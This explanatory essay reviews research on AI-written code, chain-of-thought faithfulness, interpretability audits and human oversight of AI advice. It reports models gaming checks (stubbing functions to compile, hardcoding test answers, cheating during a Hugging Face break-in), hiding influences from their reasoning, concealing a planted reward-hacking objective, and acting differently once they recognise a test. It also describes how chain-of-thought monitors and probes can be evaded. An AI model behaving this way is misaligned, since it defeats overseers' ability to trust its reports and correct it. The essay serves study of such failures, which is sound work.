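*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 people programmed with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards.

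The group without AI scored higher on average, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.738). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from that group would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The study had only 52 participants, so the true value of *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

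Screen recordings showed that participants who engaged with the material while using AI tended to learn as much as those who worked without it, but those who delegated the work learned less. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may only reflect that the more motivated ones chose to engage.

The quiz tested what people knew about the library rather than about the code they had produced. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and developers understood their own code. Each participant wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot, without knowing that a comprehension test would follow. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participant to find them. On average, people found 11% more errors in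 the code they had written by hand and finished 20% faster. Comprehension was significantly worse among those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task.

These differences are modest, but each program was a single short function that the participant had finished only a little earlier. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap would be much wider in a large system months later, or would disappear because people forget their own code too. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study in which 54 students built websites. Students who used a coding agent, which does more of the work, scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

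Other experiments found no such loss. One with 21 participants found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In a larger trial outside programming, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who had used it to explain concepts. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI harms understanding when people use it to avoid thinking about the work, but can help when they use it to learn.

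None of these experiments covers a whole organisation over several years. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, banking and defence. One, who leads digital services for a national government, was concerned about "loss of architectural visibility", meaning that people no longer see how the parts of a system fit together, which makes it harder to debug. Another, in financial analytics, described bugs hidden in large programs because AI produces code too fast for people to keep up. A third spoke of "systemic knowledge loss". The interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they describe a kind of loss that tests on single functions would miss.

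### How secure is the code?

Several research groups have measured security flaws in AI-written code. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories and found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of them. The rates were highest in Python. Scanners look for familiar patterns, so they raise some false alarms and miss many mistakes in a program's logic.

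In 2025 Mark Vero and colleagues used a more direct test, called BaxBench. They had models write the server side of small web applications for 392 tasks, then attacked the programs that worked. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. A widely quoted figure of 45% appears to come from Veracode, a company that sells security testing and so has an interest in a high number.

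These measurements are from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better, though *AI Security Priorities* reported in 2026 that AI systems often produce insecure code. The measurements also don't show that AI code is worse than human code, because they include no comparison with people doing the same work. But a company can end up with more flaws even if AI code has no more flaws per change than its engineers' code. If the company merges 3.1 times as many changes, flaws per change have to fall by about two-thirds to keep the total from rising.

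People will find fewer of those flaws if they trust the code too much. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which developers skipped critical review of AI-generated code and rated it more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

### Will people stop reading code altogether?

Some computer scientists expect human-readable code to disappear, which goes further than Welsh's prediction that models would write most programs. Models now write tidy code with sensible names because they learned from code that people wrote. If developers train them only to produce programs that run fast and pass tests, training won't reward clarity. Similarly, early Go programs learned from human games, while later ones learned by playing against themselves and made moves that experts struggled to explain. People might eventually study software by running experiments on it instead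 of reading its code, and have a model make any changes.

A search that rewards only performance can produce code that specialists can't explain, as it did with the short evolved programs. But Sumner asked for code his team could maintain, and got it. The paper he wrote with colleagues also cites an experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, in which developers who took over code written with AI's help found it no harder to maintain than other code. For now, companies can have readable code if they ask for it, so the more immediate problem is code that nobody reads.

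The most optimistic of the three common replies to this worry is that nobody needs to read the code because a model can document and explain it. Explanations can help, as the trial with 211 participants showed, but someone has to check them. When Sumner told Claude to get all the code to compile, it replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and added suspiciously long comments to document its workarounds. He had the AI reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

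Even an accurate explanation doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In another part of Bun, Claude used the number 64 where the original had 2,048, and left a comment marking it as a stand-in for a later phase. Two AI reviewers went over the code, but the number stayed. The change cut how many file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

A second copy of the same model is a weaker check than an independent reviewer, because the two copies are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in ten. Only one fault in a hundred would get past both if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten would if they always missed the same faults. A telecoms architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed therefore wants separate AI systems to write the code and its checks. This should help, though models from different companies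 may also miss the same faults if they learned from similar code.

A person can check some of the model's explanations without reading the program. For example, she can test whether the expense program ever pays a claim twice by submitting the same one twice. It is much harder to test, just by using the program, whether anything else in it depends on a particular function.

Another reply is that tests and specifications can provide the assurance that used to come from reading the code. Bun is the best evidence for this. Nineteen known faults is a small number for a program of that size, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. But Bun's tests existed before the translation and described a program that already worked. With a new program, someone has to decide what the tests should require, just as someone has to get the specification right for formal verification. If the model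 writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. An interviewee in Bosch and colleagues' study warned that agents sometimes cheat by writing the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem.

The third reply, that large teams never understood all their code anyway, is true. The company that He and colleagues studied has about 6.5 million lines of code. Reading 2,400 lines a day, one person would need around 2,700 working days, or more than ten years. But a team doesn't need anyone who knows everything, as long as somebody knows each part, and that person was usually its author. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, calls the loss of this shared understanding "cognitive debt". Companies have always lost some of it as people forgot or left, but now a program can go into use without anyone ever having understood it. In *Your Programming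 Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who worked with AI considered 45% of their code their own, compared with 81% for those who worked without it.

On the Friday night when the hotels were paid twice, the engineer could ask a model to find the fault. It would probably read the 5,000 lines faster than she could, and it might well be right. But unless someone had saved its earlier work, it would have no record of why the program was written that way. It might also refuse to help, as commercial models did when Hugging Face was investigating its break-in. If it did offer a fix, she would have to decide whether to trust it in a program that moves money.

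He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of code that people no longer review. The expense company could leave the layout of its monthly report to the model but assign a named engineer to the code that makes payments. It could also test the engineer's understanding as Oertel and colleagues did, by planting an error in a copy of the program and seeing whether she finds it.

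## Do a model's written reasoning and its internals show why it acted?

An engineer can read the code that makes a payment, whoever wrote it, but she can't read the model that decides whether an expense counts as parking. Many models, however, write out their reasoning before they act. For example, after the expense system rejects a hotel claim for exceeding the nightly cap, an agent might write, "The policy treats parking as a separate expense, so I will claim the room and the parking separately," and then file two smaller claims.

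An accountant who finds this reasoning in the log needs to know whether she can follow it, whether it includes every step that leads to two claims, and whether those steps are why the agent filed two claims. It is easy to follow and does lead to two claims. But the agent may have split the bill to get past the cap and used parking as an excuse.

### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two scores for a chain of thought, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is how well a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is there. Their examples include these responses to an English question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

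| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| A full solution in German | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of Pythagoras | 4 | 3 |
| A full solution in English | 4 | 4 |

The German solution scores 0 for legibility because the researchers assume that the person who checks the reasoning also asked the question. It gets full marks for coverage because a translator would find every step.

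Another language model does the grading, which covers only difficult questions that the tested model answered correctly. The grading excludes easy questions because a model may be able to answer them without written reasoning, so what it writes could be an afterthought. It excludes wrong answers because a model may write muddled reasoning simply when a question is too hard for it.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested the grader by removing important steps from good chains of thought or replacing words with nonsense. Both changes lowered the scores. The researchers then graded five models on hard exam questions and puzzles. Average legibility was between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%. The grader did find some gaps. For example, Qwen3 235B's reasoning sometimes seemed to conceal a guess at a crucial step.

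The scores come from 2025 models answering test questions, so they may not carry over to an agent's long run through a company's files. The grader may also fill in a missing step that would stop a human reader. The scores are not meant to measure causes, so the sentence about parking would do well on both scores even if the agent was really trying to get past the cap.

### Slipping the model a hint

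Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by changing something that influences the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint.

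Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also tried training a model to rely more on its written reasoning for hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness improved at first, but levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. Another experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they disclosed using the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

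*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer models with public weights on the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The measured rate also depends on how acknowledgements are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by 12.9 percentage points. If one laboratory reports 60% and another reports 70%, the difference may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models.

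A hint in the question also differs from most of what influences an agent, which reads much of its material through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this difference by asking 15 models for views on matters such as a county vote about resettling refugees, while including signs of the user's own opinions. Sometimes these signs were in the user's message, and sometimes a tool returned the identical text, as if the model had looked up the user's emails or notes.

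The researchers used a stricter test than whether the model mentioned the material. They checked whether its reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If *C* is the share of answers that follow the user's opinion, and *V* is the share of those for which the reasoning records the decision, then the share of unrecorded influence is

*U* = *C* × (1 − *V*)

For example, if half of a model's answers follow the user's opinion, and the decision to do so appears in the written reasoning in 60% of those cases, the reasoning omits the opinion's influence in 20% of all cases (0.5 × 0.4).

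All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the material came through a tool than when it came in a user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven of them, in some cases because their reasoning became less complete when the material came from users.

This is a problem for anyone investigating a prompt injection, because the hidden line in the hotel invoice also reached the agent through a tool. But the experiment tested opinions rather than malicious commands, and the researchers wrote the tool calls into the conversation in advance, so the models had not chosen to look anything up.

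### What does an omission prove?

A chain of thought can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model computes with a huge number of quantities at once, so any short account in words has to omit most of them.

Researchers ran hint tests on three small models, and the usual measure classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced the written reasoning with three dots and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. In many of the tests, the answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains, and in one test it changed for 60%.

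They also generated many chains of thought for each question. Suppose 20 attempts end in the hinted answer and two of them mention the hint. The chance that a random selection of ten includes at least one mention is

1 − (10 × 9) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.76

For one model, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts when the hint came from a professor. It barely increased when the hint was in the question's metadata, so repeated attempts reveal only some influences. An auditor is also investigating one particular run. If its reasoning doesn't mention the cap, it doesn't help her much that another run's reasoning might have.

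Even so, an influence that the written reasoning omits may still affect the answer through that reasoning. Researchers can test this by removing the hint and having the model answer from the chain of thought it wrote when the hint was present. If it still gives the hinted answer, at least part of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found such effects in chains that never mentioned the hint. Similarly, the rejected claim may have led the model to write the sentence about parking, which may then have led it to file two claims. In that case, the accountant would see a real cause of the two claims, but not the rejected claim, which is the cause she needs to know about.

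Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They showed other AI models a case, such as a description of a patient, along with the answer and explanation that the model under test had given. The observers then had to predict its answer for a slightly different patient. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

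*G* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of a third (0.1/0.3). Across 18 models, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

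But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This method comes closest to measuring understandability as defined at the start, but the observers were AI models, and people might do better or worse with the same explanations. The cases were also single yes-or-no decisions, which are easier to predict than an agent's next 50 steps.

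### Why companies still read it

Written reasoning can be useful even if it isn't a faithful account of everything that happened. A security team can catch a cheating agent if the agent writes about cheating often enough. OpenAI reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, but nobody was monitoring it at the time.

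Another reason to expect written reasoning to matter more on hard tasks is that a conventional language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper. Anthropic acknowledges that its hint questions were too easy to require this. On harder tasks, it might be difficult for a model to leave out the reasoning that determined its answer.

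This advantage may not last. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this visibility into AI reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers have also built experimental models that do more of their reasoning internally, without putting it into words.

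Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to why it acted. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating but stop writing about it. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on chains of thought.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish regular measurements so that outsiders can follow the trend. They recommend several tests of faithfulness, because each detects a different problem. A hint test can show that the model made up its reasons afterwards. Deleting or altering reasoning steps can show whether the model needed them. Rewording the reasoning can show whether the model depends on its exact phrasing in a way that no reader would notice. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish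 and found that none reports a full set of such tests.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers measure a model's internal calculations to try to avoid relying on what it writes. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list may be thousands of numbers long. Researchers can record all these numbers, but working out what they represent is difficult.

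One simple approach is to look for a direction in the model's activations. Suppose a developer records activations from 500 runs in which the agent knowingly worked around a rule and 500 in which it didn't. She averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that defines the direction. For any new activation *h*, the score *h*·*v* measures how far *h* points in that direction. This kind of detector, called a probe, adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated *h*.

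The probe may have learned the wrong thing. If all the rule-breaking runs involved hotels and the others involved taxis, it may only detect hotels. The model may also represent information that plays no part in its decision. To test whether the direction matters, the developer can remove it and let the model continue:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

Here *u* is *v* scaled to a length of one. If *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes only the part of *h* along *u*. If the agent then stops splitting hotel bills but still files ordinary claims correctly, the direction probably helped cause the splitting. If the agent stops working altogether, she has learned very little.

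To use a probe, the developer has to know what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that can find directions without being told what they should mean. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

The *d*s are directions, usually called features, and all but a few of the *a*s are zero for any given activation. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and when the researchers amplified it enough, the model claimed to be the bridge.

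Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which in turn led to features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California's, the model answered Sacramento.

They also found a clear case of a false explanation. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Their traces gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured only part of what the model did.

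### Finding a planted objective

The Dallas example is an easy case because the researchers already knew the answer depended on Texas. In an audit, nobody knows in advance what is inside the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic simulated this in 2025 by giving a model a hidden objective and having teams search for it.

The researchers trained the model to please reward models, which score answers during training. They had it read invented documents about the flaws of these reward models, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. It learned to exploit the flaws, even adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It also exploited some flaws it had read about but never practised exploiting. The researchers also trained it not to admit the objective when asked.

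Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

The game supports giving auditors more than query access, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also used unusual prompts and searched the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A real developer may have no such documents, because nobody writes down an objective that a model picks up by accident. Only one team had access to neither the weights nor the data, so its failure may have been bad luck.

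A larger test in 2026, AuditBench, gave a less favourable result. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Tools that read the models' internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the models varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent reach the right conclusion. An investigator has to recognise which of a hundred features matters, and the agent was often poor at that.

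### Words the model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method whose results are easier to read. It lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

The lens is based on a small experiment that a computer can do with calculus. Change one number in an activation slightly, and the numbers in the model's final layer change too, for that token and those after it. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. The effects depend on the text, so the researchers averaged them over a thousand prompts:

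*J* = average of (change in the final layer) / (change in *h*)

Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates the typical effect of *h* on the final layer. The model's output step then turns the result into a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Averaging separates concepts the model could talk about in many situations from those that happen to affect the next word in one text.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed words it didn't write, such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another example, the lens showed that the model had recognised suspicious search results as a prompt injection. An operator who saw such a signal while the expense agent was reading the doctored invoice could stop the payment.

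Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens detects the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space to check whether the model uses it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic reports in its summary that once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. These findings suggest that the patterns are part of how the model reasons.

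The researchers also applied the lens to models with planted faults. They had trained one to please reward models, much like the model in the auditing game, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in it. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in another model, which tended to write malicious code. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well. A developer who looked only at the original results would have thought the model safer than it was.

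These are the strongest results so far for reading what a model doesn't write, because they combine readable output with interventions. But the basic lens only works with concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Much of what the model does, such as recalling simple facts, doesn't depend on the J-space. A habit of splitting hotel bills could be just as automatic and not show up there. An auditor who didn't know what the researchers had planted might also overlook clues like "reward" and "bias" among hundreds of other words.

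### How much should people expect from interpretability?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for reading models' internals in his 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". He says AI will soon be so powerful and so central to the economy that it would be "basically unacceptable" not to know how it works. A model that deceives people may behave well whenever they test it, so good behaviour doesn't prove that a model is honest. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power before it is deployed. He sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems with interpretability by 2027, but fears that very powerful AI might arrive first.

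If Amodei is right, audits should improve quickly, and teams should become able to find accidental faults as well as planted ones in the largest models, without relying on the training data to reveal them. The Jacobian lens is a step in that direction. But AuditBench suggests that as of early 2026, the tools were still far from reliable when an AI investigator used them.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the same year in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few mechanisms a person can grasp. They doubt that anyone could compress a model, which may take up a terabyte, into a short explanation without losing the details that matter. They also point to a decade of promising methods that disappointed, including attribution maps, which often missed planted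 bugs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported that its sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and reduced its work on them.

On this view, explaining more and more individual calculations will not add up to an understanding of the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect more from studying high-level patterns, such as a direction associated with honesty, just as forecasters study storms rather than molecules. Later evidence fits their view fairly well, since probes and the Jacobian lens both work with whole concepts and neither requires a complete account of the underlying circuits. However, an auditor rarely needs to understand the whole model. To explain the split hotel bills, she needs to know whether the cap or the parking caused them, and she might learn that from an intervention even if the rest of the model remains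 unexplained.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these two in "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", also from 2025. He thinks current methods leave too much of a model unexplained to prove that it has no dangerous objective. A search that finds no deception may have missed it in the part of the model that the tools can't read. But he is equally doubtful that tests of behaviour can prove there is no such objective, so he would use both, along with monitoring of written reasoning, and hope that one method catches what another misses.

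If Nanda is right, interpretability will keep finding real problems that other methods miss, and will also keep missing some. This view best fits the results so far. The lens revealed that a model had recognised a test, which was not apparent from its behaviour alone, but prompts did better than internal tools on AuditBench. Companies can also draw the clearest advice from this view, since they can use a partial tool now without waiting to find out whether a complete one is possible.

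### What can a developer or auditor use today?

Anyone investigating the split hotel bill should start with the agent's written reasoning, because reading it takes little effort and it may reveal an improper motive. If the agent wrote "two smaller claims will get past the cap", that is a good reason to stop it and investigate. The sentence about parking is weaker evidence that the agent had no such motive, because models in the hint experiments often left out what had influenced them.

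She can then test the explanation by replaying the run several times from just before the split, with the earlier rejection removed. If the agent files two claims just as often without the rejection, getting past the cap probably wasn't its reason. If it files one claim instead, the cap mattered, whatever it wrote about parking. She could also check how it handles a few bills without parking. None of this requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who kept good records could do it too, if the supplier still offers the same model.

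A developer who has the weights can also run probes on every step. Probes work best as a first filter, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 10 runs in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It will catch 9 harmful runs and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand will be real. The developer could have a slower, more expensive monitor read the reasoning and actions in the flagged runs, and people could then review only the few that still look suspicious.

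If a model's weights aren't public, an outside auditor can examine its raw reasoning and activations only if the developer cooperates. Companies often give customers a summary of the reasoning and almost never provide activations from their best models. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers let qualified outsiders read the raw chains of thought and verify relevant details of the model's architecture. Several companies gave METR access to raw chains of thought for a trial risk assessment in early 2026. Anyone with enough computing power can record and change the activations of a model with public weights, and Jacobian lens readings for some of these models are already online.

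## Do people oversee AI better when it shows them more?

A probe's alarm or a suspicious line in a chain of thought prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Many designers hope that people who can see how a system works will rely on it when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. EU lawmakers are partly counting on this, since the AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from an AI, varying how much of the AI they can see, and counting their mistakes.

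Suppose the expense agent proposes a decision on each of 100 claims and gets 90 right, while an employee working alone would get 85 right. Her review improves accuracy only if the two of them together get more than 90 right. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *R* her accuracy when the proposal is right, and *S* her accuracy when it is wrong. Their joint accuracy is

*T* = (1 − *q*)*R* + *qS*

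If she accepts 95% of the right proposals and corrects 40% of the wrong ones, *T* = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895. Per 100 proposals, she fixes four mistakes and introduces four or five new ones, so the company would have done slightly better without her review. An explanation that only makes her more trusting would raise *R* and lower *S*, and *T* might hardly change. A good experiment therefore reports *R* and *S* separately.

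### An apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some people saw the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. The formula used two facts about the apartment for some people and eight for others. The predictions were almost always identical, so differences in people's behaviour came from the display.

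In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which is one measure of understanding it. But they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, even though it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, invented so that the model's price would be far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this price *less* than people who saw only the result. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices closer to the US average.

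The formula may have taken up too much of people's attention. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew they would get help from a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, some displays included a note that the apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

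The third experiment also measured how far the model's advice moved people:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is a person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the simplest visible formula as to the most complicated hidden one.

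The participants were online workers rather than estate agents, and the most surprising result depends largely on one invented apartment. Still, that result came from a controlled comparison that the researchers repeated. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting it, although designers often assume the two abilities go together.

### Explanations make people agree

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in earlier evidence for explanations. It lists eight studies in which people did better with an AI's explained advice than without it, but in every one the AI alone would have done better still. People could therefore have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often.

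To remove this shortcut, the researchers chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. When the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, accuracy was 88%, not significantly different from 89%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written or selected them.

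Explanations of the AI's answers tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they also made people less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence *against* the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with fewer of the low-confidence answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts an answer still has to work out the right one.

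The confidence figure was the simplest display and worked as well as any other. But the researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence in the review tasks to match how often it was right, and participants learned after each question whether they had answered correctly. An employee who approves an agent's action usually gets neither a reliable confidence figure nor prompt feedback.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

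If people accept advice because they haven't thought about the question, a designer could make them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong for three of the 12 meals.

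Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, making their own choice, or waiting 30 seconds. The table combines these three delays because they did not differ significantly from one another. The table covers only the first step, identifying the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
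| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The delays helped people resist wrong advice, but those people still did much worse on meals where the advice was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, we can calculate from the table that people who saw the advice immediately were correct about 72% of the time when it was right: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72. The same calculation for delayed advice gives about 67%. The delays therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right.

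These figures imply that a delay improves accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong (5/24 ≈ 0.21). For an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, a delay would be worthwhile only if missing an error did at least 26 times as much harm as rejecting a good action. A missed error could easily be that harmful when the agent is deleting a folder, but not when it is renaming a file. The estimate is rough because it relies on rounded averages and assumes that people would behave the same way with a much more reliable AI.

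People also tended to handle wrong advice better when they liked and trusted the system less. A company that picks the interface users like most might therefore pick one with which they catch fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in average trust or preference between immediate and delayed advice, but people rated the delayed versions as more complex. The delays appeared to help people more if they enjoy demanding thought.

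### Do these results apply to agents?

The older experiments used single predictions, but the same pattern has appeared with language models. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check a source, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer.

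An agent acts over many steps, and a person can sometimes change its course. In 2025 Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people use agents for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The researchers varied whether people could edit the agent's plan and whether they took part in carrying it out. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong.

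Editing a plan has clearer benefits when the user is an expert in the subject. Kevin Feng and colleagues built Cocoa, which lets scientists edit a research plan and divide its steps between themselves and an agent. In a study with 16 researchers, participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat interface. This suggests that editing plans helps experts control an agent, but it doesn't show that it helps them notice when the agent has done something wrong.

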